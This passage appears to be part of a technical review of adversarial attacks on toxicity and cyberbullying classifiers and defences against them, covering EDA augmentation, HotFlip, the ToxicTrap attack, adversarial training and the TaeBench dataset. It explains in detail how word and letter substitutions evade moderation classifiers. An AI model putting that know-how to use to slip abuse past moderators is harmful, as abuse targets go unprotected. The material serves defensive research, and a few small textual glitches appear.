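| Hate BERT+ | 0.394 | 0.262 | 0.109 | 0.535 |
| BART | 0.378 | 0.243 | 0.140 | 0.536 |
| GPT-2 | 0.303 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.550 |

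The mean gains here are recalculated from the individual results because three of the printed means don't match them. For EDA, Emmery and colleagues print −0.114, but the seven entries are −0.033, −0.017, 0.015, −0.020, 0.034, −0.010 and −0.098, which average −0.018. EDA's copies therefore had almost no effect against other methods, whereas a mean of −0.114 would have meant serious harm. The means for Hate BERT and Hate BERT+ (printed as 0.111 and 0.130) appear to be swapped.

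The error affects a comparison in the paper's text. Emmery and colleagues put the gap between EDA's gain on its own texts and its gain elsewhere at 0.156. They got this by subtracting 0.114 from 0.270, which drops the mean's minus sign. The correct gap is 0.288. For the six methods that substitute words using language models, they give an average gap of 0.026, but the table's figures yield 0.093. The conclusion that EDA transfers worse still holds.

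Training on Masked BERT's copies raised recall on other methods' texts the most, by 0.158. Adding this to the average of 0.399 gives 0.557, slightly above the unaugmented classifier's recall on unaltered messages. However, F1 on unaltered messages fell from 0.563 to 0.538. The size of this drop is uncertain because scores varied between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.014 for both classifiers. Hate BERT may be the better choice, because its copies raised recall on other methods' texts by 0.130 and left F1 practically unchanged. The F1 result is easy to overlook in the paper because the mean is misprinted.

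### Why varied substitutes transferred better

Masked BERT and BART, which choose substitutes without access to the original word, transferred better than Dropout BERT and Hate BERT, whose substitutes stay closer to it. EDA lowered the unaugmented classifier's recall the least and did not transfer. Emmery and colleagues conclude that substitutes give better protection when they are more varied and further from the original word.

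One possible reason is that, after ten passes over the originals, the classifier probably already gives a high score to a copy that replaces "stupid" with "dumb", so the loss is low and training on the copy changes the classifier little. A copy that replaces "dweeb" with "teenager" is likely to score lower. To raise that score, training has to give more weight to "teenager" or to the rest of the message. Giving more weight to the rest of the message helps the classifier whatever substitute an evader picks. A wide range of substitutes is also more likely to include words that the other methods produce.

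GPT-2's texts differed most from the originals, but training on them raised recall on the other methods' texts by only 0.073, so variety alone isn't enough. The choice of words to replace also matters. Dropout BERT+ and Hate BERT+ share a word selector, and each raised recall on the other's texts by 0.238. On texts from the four language-model methods that used naive Bayes to choose words, their gains averaged only 0.121 and 0.110. A defender who wrongly guesses which words an evader will replace can still expect some benefit, at least when both use similar language models.

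Substitutes further from the original are also more likely to change the meaning. Emmery and colleagues measured this with METEOR, which counts matching words and synonyms, and BERTScore, which compares the texts' internal vectors. The methods that preserved meaning better had less effect on the classifier. METEOR gives EDA an advantage because both use WordNet, and BERTScore missed some obvious errors. For "I don't get why people like u", masked BERT's top candidate was "I don't get why they want u", with a BERTScore of 0.809. Its fifth, "I don't get why boys hate u", sounds sympathetic but scored 0.807.

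Emmery and colleagues argue that preserving meaning generally doesn't matter if the only aim is robustness. That seems too lenient, because the test sets also contain substitutions that change the meaning. If a classifier flags "I don't get why boys hate u", this counts as a correctly detected bullying message, although a moderator would call it a false alarm. Some of the gain in recall may therefore be useless in practice, but we can't tell how much without human ratings of the copies.

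There is evidence that keeping altered copies close to the original text improves performance on ordinary text. Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, found that word substitutions made by BERT changed the correct label of more than 6% of texts. Discarding copies whose vectors were too far from the original's reduced this to 0.05% and raised F1 by 0.7%. They did not test evasion, so their filter might also remove the copies that help most against it.

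### Does adding only bullying messages explain the gain?

Every copy had the label "bullying", so the classifier may simply have learned to flag more messages of all kinds, which would raise recall on any test set. Emmery and colleagues didn't alter any harmless messages, and they report neither the number of false alarms nor the augmented classifiers' recall on the original messages.

Their results on texts altered by EDA give a rough idea of the size of this effect. EDA lowered the unaugmented classifier's recall by only 0.039, from 0.537 to 0.498. Training on copies made by masked BERT raised recall on the altered texts by 0.106, to 0.604, and the other five language-model substitution methods raised it by between 0.101 and 0.114. Recovering the recall lost to EDA can account for less than half of each gain, so these classifiers probably flagged more of the original messages too.

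Training on masked BERT's copies raised recall by an average of 0.194 on texts altered by the other five language-model methods. If the general increase was about 0.1, it accounts for around half of this gain, and the rest may come from the classifier learning about substitutions.

Recall and F1 together give an estimate of how much precision fell with augmentation. A recall of 0.537 and an F1 of 0.563 imply a precision of about 0.59 before augmentation. If recall on unaltered messages rose by 0.1 while F1 fell to 0.538, precision must have dropped to about 0.47. On the test set, the classifier would then catch 56 more bullying messages and wrongly flag about 200 more harmless ones.

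But adding more bullying examples doesn't always have this effect. EDA made a similar number of copies, but recall on the other methods' texts did not rise. The classifier may have learned to recognise EDA's edits, which occurred only in bullying messages. Its recall on EDA's texts rose to 0.768, far above what the unaugmented classifier achieved on unaltered messages. The classifier trained on GPT-2's output caught 90% of GPT-2's test texts, even though some were not abusive, so it had probably learned to recognise GPT-2's style.

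A fair comparison would include a classifier trained on unchanged duplicates of the bullying messages. In *A little goes a long way*, Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for threats in the Jigsaw comments. They kept 25 threats and 7,955 other comments, then added only threats, bringing their number to 500. Without augmentation, BERT flagged no threats. Repeating each threat 20 times raised its recall to 0.36, compared with 0.29 for replacing words with WordNet synonyms and 0.18 for replacing them with embedding neighbours. Repetition probably matters less with 4,789 bullying messages than with 25 threats, but Emmery and colleagues' experiment can't rule out its effect. A stricter test would also alter harmless messages and count how many the classifier flags.

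### EDA on small datasets

Emmery and colleagues also trained and tested classifiers on each collection separately, and some of their results fit Wei and Zou's expectation that EDA helps most when training data is scarce. On unaltered messages, EDA raised F1 from 0.436 to 0.476 on MySpace, from 0.150 to 0.226 on YouTube, and from 0.596 to 0.630 on one of two Twitter collections. F1 fell from 0.308 to 0.290 on the other Twitter collection and from 0.621 to 0.591 on the much larger Ask.fm collection. The four small collections have fewer than 450 bullying messages each, and only about a tenth of those were used for testing, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

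*A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* reports a clearer benefit. Adding EDA copies to its 1,000 original posts raised the macro-F1 of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, from 0.773 to 0.799, while repeating the posts left it unchanged. Half of the EDA copies were hateful and half were not, so the classifier couldn't treat EDA's edits as a sign of hate. But only about a quarter of the posts in the source data were hateful, and repetition presumably kept that proportion, so part of EDA's advantage may come from balancing the classes.

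In Juuti and colleagues' experiment with only 25 threats, EDA worked worse for BERT than plain repetition, with recall of 0.06 against 0.36 and precision of 0.21 against 0.49. They suggest that BERT performs poorly on such noisy text because it learned from cleaner documents. For a logistic regression that counts short strings of characters, EDA worked about as well as repetition. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) similarly found that, in classifying opinions, EDA helped logistic regression and random forests more than BERT. BERT benefited most from substitutes selected by a language model to fit the sentence.

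## Training on examples found by attacking the classifier: ToxicTrap

In the toxicity experiments described so far, the programs that made the training copies never used the classifier that later trained on them. Adversarial training uses the classifier to find copies that fool it, and the main drawback is the amount of computation this takes.

### HotFlip: one gradient instead of thousands of trials

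Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, greatly reduced this cost for classifiers that take single characters as input. Their program estimates the effect of every possible letter substitution from one gradient. If *J* is the classifier's loss, replacing letter *a* with letter *b* at a given position changes it by roughly

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

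where *x*⁽ᵃ⁾ is the input that equals 1 if the position holds the letter *a* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, at the fourth letter of "idiot", the derivative is 0.2 for "o" and 0.9 for "p". Changing the word to "idipt" should then raise the loss by about 0.7. The program picks the substitution with the largest estimated rise. A comment of 100 letters has 2,500 possible substitutions, and trying each would take 2,500 runs of the classifier. HotFlip needs one run forwards through the network and one backwards.

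Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a news topic classifier. During training, they used a single gradient to change 20% of the characters in each text at once. They tested the classifier against a stronger attack, which recalculated the gradient as it went along and kept the ten most promising altered texts at each step (beam search).

| Training data | Error on unaltered stories | Attack success rate |
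|---|---|---|
| Original stories only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random letter changes, found without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's letter changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random letter changes, the nearest equivalent here to ordinary augmentation, gave almost no protection. The comparison favours HotFlip's copies, because the test attack also used gradients to choose its letters. That attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time against the best classifier, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute mainly to the test attack being stronger than the one they had used in training.

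HotFlip's letter estimates don't carry over directly to subword models, which have no separate input for each letter. But attackers can still use a gradient to find the words that matter most. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, did this to speed up TextFooler, which normally ranks words by deleting each in turn. The, time needed to attack 1,000 film reviews fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. Their own attack, A2T, also uses a smaller model to compare sentences, and it took 5,988 seconds.

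### How ToxicTrap searches

Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon Web Services presented the ToxicTrap attack in 2023. In their opening example, the attack replaced "idiot" in "The village idiot" with a slightly cruder insult, and the classifier's toxicity score fell from 92.83% to 0.066%. After adversarial training, the classifier gave the altered phrase a score of 86.84%.

They built ToxicTrap with the TextAttack library, so it has the four parts described earlier: a goal, a transformation, constraints and a search method.

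A ToxicTrap attack succeeds when the classifier changes its verdict on a text from toxic to "benign". For the Davidson tweets, which have three classes, moving a tweet from "hateful" to "offensive" doesn't count. A multilabel classifier gives separate scores for "benign" and for five kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. To fool it, the attack must raise the benign score above 0.5 and leave every toxic score below 0.5. The program therefore adds up the benign score and one minus each toxic score, and looks for changes that raise the total.

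The transformation generates possible replacements for each word. In the recommended version, the replacements are misspellings (an inserted, deleted or swapped letter, or a homoglyph) and the word's 20 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted word vectors.

ToxicTrap applies the same part-of-speech and sentence filters as TextFooler, leaves stop words unchanged, and alters at most 10% of the words in a text.

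There are too many combinations of candidates to try them all. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of altered versions as (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1, for *W* words with *T* substitutes each. The 13-word comment about Sam has six words that are not stop words, so 20 neighbours for each would give about 86 million versions, without counting misspellings. Limiting how many words can be altered reduces this number, but it still grows quickly in longer comments. ToxicTrap instead alters one word at a time, in the order given by the blanking test described earlier.

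Bespalov and colleagues compared this with other search methods on three classifiers. Two use DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Jigsaw comments. One of these is binary (toxic or not) and the other is multilabel. The third is a BERT model for the Davidson tweets. The table shows the results for the binary classifier and the tweet classifier before any adversarial training.

| Search method | Jigsaw: success rate | Jigsaw: queries per comment | Tweets: success rate | Tweets: queries per tweet |
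|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank words by gradient | 98.7% | 27 | 67.6% | 50 |
| Rank words by blanking | 99.3% | 48 | 72.2% | 48 |
| Blanking, weighted by each word's best substitute | 99.2% | 407 | 74.7% | 179 |
| Beam search | 99.7% | 659 | 90.1% | 442 |
| Genetic search (recombines altered texts) | 92.7% | 846 | 80.5% | 1,026 |

A more thorough search barely helps on Jigsaw, because the simplest methods already fool the classifier nearly every time. On the tweets, beam search has a success rate 18 percentage points higher than blanking, so an attack that relies on blanking misses many of the tweet classifier's weaknesses.

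For training, speed matters more than finding every weakness. Blanking took 939 seconds on the Jigsaw test set and genetic search took 21,504. The training set has eight times as many toxic comments, so blanking would take roughly two hours on all of them and genetic search roughly two days. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) needed 29.9 hours to run 20 versions of ToxicTrap on the toxic comments in the test set. The gap between faster and slower search methods widens with longer texts. Yoo and colleagues found that the number of queries grows in proportion to length when the program ranks words first, and with the square of the length in beam search.

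### Which substitutes to train on

To compare sources of substitutes, Bespalov and colleagues switched off the letter edits and kept everything else the same, ranking words by blanking.

| Source of substitutes | Jigsaw (binary): success rate | Queries per comment | Time in seconds | Tweets: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 89.6% | 35 | 822 | 56.7% |
| 5 embedding neighbours | 86.0% | 31 | 749 | 33.7% |
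| 20 embedding neighbours | 96.8% | 42 | 888 | 66.7% |
| 50 embedding neighbours | 98.4% | 64 | 1,278 | 70.0% |
| Masked language model | 93.3% | 40 | 1,727 | 65.2% |

They recommend 20 neighbours, because 50 takes over 50% more queries for a small gain. Adding the letter edits back raises the attack's success rate from 96.8% to 99.3% on Jigsaw and from 66.7% to 72.2% on the tweets.

This advice is good for attacking a classifier, but less clearly good for training one. A developer who attacks 1,000 flagged Jigsaw comments gets about 860 training copies with five neighbours and 984 with 50. The extra copies help little if more of them have the wrong label, and a more distant neighbour is more likely to change the meaning. Such errors also raise the success rate, because the easiest way for an attack to succeed is to remove the insult. In one tweet, the masked language model replaced an insult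 with "child", and the classifier rated the result benign with a score of 0.915. Zhu and colleagues found that some of ToxicTrap's outputs are no longer toxic.

There are also arguments for a longer list. Emmery and colleagues found that varied substitutes protected better against other methods than close synonyms did. On the tweets, going from 5 neighbours to 20 doubles the number of copies, which matters in a training set of 20,000. Settling the question would require training a classifier on each source and attacking it again, and Bespalov and colleagues don't report such a test. Twenty neighbours is a sensible default, mainly because it yields most of the available copies with little computation.

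### Training on one attack or five

Bespalov and colleagues call their two training procedures AT1 and AT2. AT1 uses copies from one attack, ToxicTrap. AT2 combines copies from five older attacks, which the researchers adapted to elicit a "benign" verdict. Each of the five runs on the training texts until it has produced a set number of successful copies or tried every text. Training then resumes on the originals and all the copies.

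This closely follows Yoo and Qi's procedure. The important difference is that AT2 makes all its copies by attacking the original classifier, whereas Yoo and Qi attack the current model again before each pass through the data, so their copies are updated as the classifier changes. AT1 presumably works the same way as AT2, but with a single attack.

The next table gives each classifier's scores on unaltered text and the success rate of a fresh ToxicTrap attack against it. F1 and recall are macro-averages.

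| Classifier | Training | F1 | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, binary | Original texts | 0.823 | 0.794 | 99.3% |
| Jigsaw, binary | AT1 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 60.3% |
| Jigsaw, multilabel | Original texts | 0.587 | 0.515 | 98.8% |
| Jigsaw, multilabel | AT1 | 0.594 | 0.535 | 71.7% |
| Tweets | Original texts | 0.730 | 0.710 | 72.2% |
| Tweets | AT1 | 0.738 | 0.723 | 11.2% |
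| Tweets | AT2 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 6.1% |

Testing a classifier on stored attack examples can make it look much more robust than it is under a fresh attack. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 3%, and saved the altered reviews. They then trained the same model again with a different random seed and no defence. The new model classified 77% of the saved reviews correctly, but was only 2% accurate under a fresh attack.

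Attacks on the hardened classifiers also took more effort. On the binary Jigsaw classifier, the average number of queries rose from 48 to 104 per comment, and the share of altered words from 6.8% to 13.0%. Trying twice as many versions makes an evader easier to notice, and changing twice as many words may weaken the insult.

The main text and appendix label one of the AT1 results for tweets differently. The main text lists the 11.2% under an attack that ranks words by blanking, but the appendix lists it under ranking by deletion. The test used the same attack as the training if the main text is right, or a closely related one if the appendix is. The choice of ranking probably makes little difference, since attacks using the two methods had almost the same success rate against the original classifier (72.2% and 71.5%).

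A second version of AT1, with deletion in both training and testing, reduced the success rate only to 22.0%. Bespalov and colleagues therefore recommend training with blanking. But the two rankings should usually pick the same words, so the 11-point gap between them is surprising. With only one figure for each, the gap could be partly due to chance.

### What the training cost on ordinary text

After AT1, F1 stayed level or rose slightly for all three classifiers, but on Jigsaw recall rose while precision fell. The original binary classifier flagged 59.8% of the 8,909 toxic test comments. Combining this with the F1 and recall in the table gives a precision of about 0.74 before AT1 and 0.69 after it. The hardened classifier caught roughly 350 more toxic comments and wrongly flagged roughly 700 more harmless ones. Those extra errors are a small share of the roughly 176,000 harmless comments,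 and a slightly higher threshold might remove many of them.

The loss from AT2 is larger, but it is hard to tell which classes it affects. Macro recall on the tweets fell by 0.069, so recall for the three classes fell by a total of about 0.21. The test set has only 145 hateful tweets, so labelling 30 more of them "offensive" could account for the whole loss, and this would matter little to a site that removes both kinds. But if the whole loss is in the harmless class, the classifier wrongly flags about 95 more of the roughly 460 harmless tweets.

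The second possibility would also make the attack results less impressive, because a classifier that rarely labels text "benign" is hard to trick into using that label. Bespalov and colleagues don't report separate scores for each class. AUC fell only from 0.935 to 0.932, so the classifier ranks tweets almost as well as before, and part of the loss may come from where the boundary between classes is set.

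They attribute the loss to the larger number of altered copies. Yoo and Qi's results suggest that a developer could use fewer. In their tests on film reviews, attacking 20% of the training texts made the model more robust than attacking all of them. Compared with AT1, AT2 prevents about five more successful attacks per 100 but lowers F1 by 0.053. AT1 therefore looks like the better choice for tweets unless evasion is very common.

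### Why the Jigsaw classifiers stayed vulnerable

AT1 prevented most attacks on the tweet classifier but well under half of those on the Jigsaw classifiers. Under attack, the binary Jigsaw classifier went from catching about 40 of the 8,909 toxic comments to about 2,250, or one in four. That is a large improvement, but the classifier still missed too many comments for a site to rely on it.

The balance of classes probably explains much of the difference. Only 4.8% of the Jigsaw training comments are toxic, compared with 83% of the tweets. When an attack hides the most telling word, the classifier has weaker evidence and leans towards the more common class in its training data. That class is "benign" for Jigsaw, which is the label the attacker wants, but "offensive" for the tweets. This would also explain why the original tweet classifier was harder to fool than the original Jigsaw ones.

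The imbalance also limits how much adversarial training can change the data. The attacks alter only toxic texts, so adding one altered copy of each would enlarge the Jigsaw training set by about 5% and the tweet training set by 83%. Developers could give the altered Jigsaw comments more weight, or add several versions of each, but this could cause more false alarms.

Making the copies only once may be another reason. Two studies found that training on fixed copies fails against fresh attacks, though neither concerned toxicity. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compared two ways of hardening a logistic regression on non-text data. At the strongest setting, fresh attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time after training on fixed copies and 2.4% when new copies were generated throughout training. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) trained code-search models on a mixture of original and attacked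 examples. The retrained models resisted the stored attacks and still searched well, but remained highly vulnerable when the attack was run again on them. Fixed copies can't be the whole explanation for Jigsaw, though, because the tweet classifier did well with what was apparently the same procedure.

Other differences between the two experiments make the comparison less certain. Jigsaw comments are much longer than tweets, so a 10% limit on altered words allows more changes. (The average share of altered words after AT1 was above this limit on both datasets, presumably because the program always allows at least one change, which exceeds 10% in a text of fewer than ten words.) The tweet classifier also started from a version of BERT retrained on abusive text, whereas the Jigsaw classifiers used ordinary DistilBERT.

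Bespalov and colleagues tested AT2 only on the tweets, where AT1 already worked well. Training on five attacks might help more on Jigsaw, where AT1 left more room for improvement. A useful experiment would be to repeat AT1 with most of the harmless Jigsaw comments removed from the training set. If the attack success rate then fell to near the level for tweets, class balance would be the likely cause of the difference between the two datasets.

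### Was ToxicTrap new to the AT2 classifier?

The table shows that ToxicTrap overlaps with the five older attacks used to train the AT2 classifier, and much more directly than Bespalov and colleagues suggest. They describe ToxicTrap as an "unseen" attack for AT2, and suggest that AT2 resisted it because different attacks share underlying patterns.

| Attack | Substitutes | How it ranks words |
|---|---|---|
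| A2T (training) | 20 embedding neighbours | Gradient |
| TextFooler (training) | 50 embedding neighbours | Deletion |
| PWWS (training) | WordNet synonyms | Weighted blanking |
| DeepWordBug (training) | Letter insertions, deletions, swaps and replacements | Deletion |
| TextBugger (training) | Letter insertions, deletions, swaps and homoglyphs; 5 embedding neighbours | Deletion |
| ToxicTrap (test) | Letter insertions, deletions, swaps and homoglyphs; 20 embedding neighbours | Blanking |

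Every kind of substitute that ToxicTrap uses also occurs in the training attacks. A2T uses the same 20 neighbours, and TextBugger makes the same four kinds of letter edit. Only the word ranking and some of the constraints are new, and the ranking makes little difference. The 6.1% therefore shows that the classifier can withstand a new combination of familiar edits. This is still useful, because people trying to evade a classifier also reuse familiar edits.

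The training attacks were also broader than the test attack. PWWS has no constraints on meaning, and TextFooler considers 50 neighbours where ToxicTrap considers 20. Yoo and Qi tried the reverse, training BERT on a strict attack, A2T, and testing it against looser ones. On film reviews, A2T's success rate fell from 42.9% to 12.7% after the training. TextFooler's success rate fell only from 85.0% to 66.0%, although it draws on the same kind of word vectors. On Yelp reviews, it rose slightly, from 55.9% to 57.9%. A defence can therefore fail even when the attacker draws substitutes from a使familiar source, if the attacker accepts worse substitutes or searches more widely. Beam search had succeeded on 90% of the tweets before adversarial training, but Bespalov and colleagues don't report using it against the hardened classifiers.

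The ToxicTrap appendix describes a stricter design that leaves one attack out of the training and tests on it, but the printed results don't include this. Even then, leaving out TextFooler, for example, wouldn't test a new kind of edit, because the training would still include A2T and TextBugger, which also use embedding neighbours. To test a new kind of edit, one would have to leave out every attack that uses it, for instance by training only on misspellings and testing on synonyms.

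None of the six attacks rewrites a whole sentence. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, divide attacks into those on characters, words and sentences, and argue that existing defences typically cover only one of these levels. AT2 covers characters and words, but it has no examples of rewrites such as changing "Sam, you are an idiot" to "Sam, nobody could accuse you of thinking", which contains no insulting word to misspell or replace.

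## Whether an altered comment is still toxic: TaeBench

ToxicTrap counts an attack as successful whenever the classifier labels the altered comment "benign", but sometimes the alteration has made the comment benign. Zhu and colleagues give three examples of the attack's output. "Because Sword is an imbecile!" became "Because Sword is an knucklehead!", which is still an insult. But "incompetent idiots running Seattle" became "capable geeks running Seattle", and a complaint about "sophomoric idiots" who display their stupidity on Facebook became a remark about "sophomoric organisations" and their achievements. A developer who adds the "geeks" comment to the training data as "toxic" trains the classifier on a wrong label.

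### Why one word can decide the label

The toxic part of a comment is often short. For the dataset in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators marked the words that made each text toxic. The median marked passage was a single word, and "stupid" and "idiot" were among the five most common. If a poor synonym replaces a comment's only insult, the comment may no longer be toxic. A poor synonym usually doesn't change the label of a news story, or of a long film review, which tends to contain several signs of the reviewer's opinion.

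Some detoxification software tries to make text harmless by replacing its toxic words. The condBERT program in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) finds these words with a logistic regression and masks them. BERT then fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, and the program penalises candidates that the regression links to toxicity. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes other programs that find, mask and replace toxic words. The ToxicTrap attack works in nearly the same way, replacing the most toxic words with near-synonyms that lower the classifier's toxicity score. The attack is meant only to make the text look harmless to the classifier, but it can also make the text harmless, and a lower score doesn't show which has happened.

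In the tweet about a band's concerts, "wild" removed the complaint and made the label wrong. "Lousy" kept the complaint but lost the crudeness that may have earned the label, so preserving the meaning doesn't always preserve the label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives another example. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

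A label can also remain correct after a bad substitution. In a tweet that called all Americans trash, ToxicTrap changed the adjective before "trash" to "pristine", which makes little sense but is still insulting. Even with a perfect synonym, the altered comment keeps any error in the original label. Bespalov and colleagues show a tweet about annoying the neighbours with loud music, in which changing "weed" to "pot" was enough to fool the classifier. It is debatable whether the original tweet was offensive, so the altered copy's label is debatable too.

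### Why similarity scores pass antonyms

Many attacks try to preserve meaning by comparing sentence vectors from before and after the change. A simplified encoder shows why this fails. Suppose it averages the word vectors, each of length 1, and that the different words in a sentence have vectors at right angles to each other. If one of *n* words changes, and the old and new words have a cosine similarity of *c*, the similarity of the two sentences is

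$$\frac{(n-1)+c}{n}$$

In the 13-word comment about Sam, replacing "idiot" with an unrelated word (*c* = 0) gives a similarity of 12/13, or 0.92. An antonym usually has a closer vector, and with *c* = 0.7 the similarity rises to 0.98. ToxicTrap requires an angular similarity of 0.84, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88, so both replacements would pass.

Real encoders are more sophisticated, but they showed the same weakness in an antonym test by Chiang and Lee, who attribute it to how encoders are trained. Most never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words. Most attacks compare only the words around the change, which helps in a long comment. But TextFooler, for example, compares the changed word and seven words on either side. If the new word is unrelated to the original, the other 14 words still match, so the similarity in the simplified model is 14/15, or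 0.93.

Stricter thresholds improve the quality of altered text but yield far fewer examples. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. Average ratings for preserving meaning, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 across three sets of reviews. The attack's success rate fell from 85% or more to below 15% on all five datasets. From 9,595 film reviews, the original attack produced 7,382 training examples and the stricter one only 825. Training on the stricter set gave slightly better accuracy on unaltered reviews, but neither set made the model significantly more robust to new attacks.

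Part-of-speech and grammar checks don't catch changes in meaning, because words with opposite meanings, such as "capable" and "incompetent", can both be adjectives and fit the same sentences. Grammar checkers also miss many grammatical errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each news text, LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

### How Zhu and colleagues filtered the examples

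Zhu and colleagues added a check on toxicity itself. They ran 20 versions of ToxicTrap and the five older attacks from AT2 against three classifiers, two trained on Jigsaw comments and one on the Davidson tweets. This produced 936,742 altered texts, two-thirds of them from ToxicTrap. They then filtered the texts in four steps:

1. They removed exact duplicates.
2. They removed texts in which LanguageTool found poor grammar.
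3. They removed texts that a BERT model rated as unnatural, after training it on 2,370 human ratings.
4. They kept only texts that two models both judged toxic. One was Mistral 7B, a small language model with five worked examples in its prompt. The other was a RoBERTa classifier further trained on human labels for altered comments.

The 264,672 texts that passed the filters make up TaeBench. Annotators rated 200 random texts from each stage to check the filters. Three people judged toxicity and three judged whether a person could plausibly have written the text, with a fourth to settle disagreements.

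| Stage | Texts left | Share of raw texts | Rated toxic | Rated natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 100% | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 50.73% | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 45.38% | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Naturalness filter | 401,782 | 42.89% | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| Toxicity filter (TaeBench) | 264,672 | 28.25% | 94.17% | 85.99% |

These percentages come from samples of 200 and have margins of error of three to six points, so only the larger differences are meaningful. The grammar and naturalness filters did not measurably raise the share of toxic texts. The toxicity filter raised it by about six points, but the percentages imply that it removed roughly 104,000 toxic texts along with 33,000 harmless ones.

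The model judges were weaker than they appear from their scores. Mistral's accuracy was 76%, but if its test examples resembled the raw output, labelling every text toxic would have been about 88% accurate and would have matched the RoBERTa model's F1 of 94%. The filter threw out toxic texts that at least one judge failed to recognise. These probably include some of the subtler disguises, which a hardened classifier most needs to learn. Language models also struggle to judge attacks on chatbots. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared their verdicts with human labels and found that they were only slightly better than chance on average and tended to overestimate the attacks' success.

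Human ratings also have problems. Zhu and colleagues' annotators used a broad definition of toxicity that covered even a non-explicit request for sex advice, whereas the prompt for Mistral asked about "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". Under the narrower definition, the share of toxic texts might be lower than 94%. The guidelines also let annotators look at the original comment when a text was hard to understand, which could influence their judgement. Kurita and colleagues avoided this by never showing a rater both versions. When raters compare two versions, Morris and colleagues recommend asking whether the change preserves the meaning, because people may call two texts "similar" just for sharing most of their words.

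| Check | What it catches | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "Bollocks" in place of an adjective | Passes "capable" for "incompetent" |
| Similarity of counter-fitted word vectors | Most antonyms and unrelated words | Passes milder words and synonyms for the wrong sense |
| Sentence similarity | Some texts with many altered words | Passes a single antonym |
| Two model judges | About two-thirds of the harmless texts | Rejects about three in ten toxic texts |
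| Human raters | Most changes of meaning | Depends on the definition and the question, and is too slow for 900,000 texts |

The best comparison for opinions is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), in which 378 people labelled reviews as positive or negative. They correctly labelled 88.78% of the unaltered reviews but only 71.86% of those altered by nine word-replacement attacks. They correctly labelled 55.4% of the reviews altered by the masked-model attacks BAE and CLARE, which is not much better than guessing, and 85.9% of those altered by TextFooler.

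Even TaeBench's raw texts did better than the average for altered reviews, which seems to contradict the idea that toxicity labels are more fragile. But the raw texts include misspellings, which rarely change the meaning, and most of the attacks that produced them limited the share of altered words. Zhu and colleagues also give no ratings for the unaltered comments. The argument that removing one insult can make a comment harmless is convincing for short comments, but a fair test would run the same attacks on comments and reviews.

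### What mislabelled copies teach the classifier

Suppose a developer adds 10,000 "toxic" copies to the 159,000 Jigsaw Wikipedia comments, and 30% of the copies are harmless. The 3,000 errors are less than 2% of the training set, but they all label harmless text as toxic, and they are concentrated in comments containing the substitute words. Say that "wild" occurs in 100 harmless original comments and 150 mislabelled copies. If the classifier has no other way to distinguish these comments, it minimises logarithmic loss by giving each a score equal to the share labelled toxic, 150/250 or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it would then flag similar comments for containing "wild", including praise for a concert.

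The errors also distort the attack success rate if the tester makes the test copies the same way. Suppose the tester makes 10,000 new copies from comments that the classifiers flag, and 7,000 of the copies are toxic and 3,000 are harmless. One classifier, trained on all the noisy copies, flags 85% of each kind. Another, trained only on valid copies, flags 85% of the toxic copies but only 10% of the harmless ones.

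| | Trained on all copies | Trained on valid copies |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic copies flagged, out of 7,000 | 5,950 | 5,950 |
| Harmless copies flagged, out of 3,000 | 2,550 | 300 |
| Measured attack success rate | 15% | 37.5% |
| Attack success rate on toxic copies only | 15% | 15% |

Both classifiers miss the same number of toxic copies, but the one trained on valid copies raises 2,250 fewer false alarms. Its measured attack success rate is still more than twice as high, because that rate counts every unflagged copy as a successful attack, including copies that are no longer toxic.

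Training on near-synonyms may also make a classifier less sensitive to changes that matter. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while randomly replacing words with close neighbours. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%. But when they replaced a word with its antonym, which changed the right answer, the model kept its old answer 63% of the time, up from 57%. For RoBERTa, this rate rose from 56% to 67%. A toxicity classifier with the same fault might treat "capable geeks" much like "incompetent idiots".

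Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on copies with words replaced by antonyms, and pushing the vectors of these copies away from those of the originals. This lowered BERT's failure rate on antonyms to about 35%, but synonym attacks then succeeded about 26% of the time.

### Training on TaeBench

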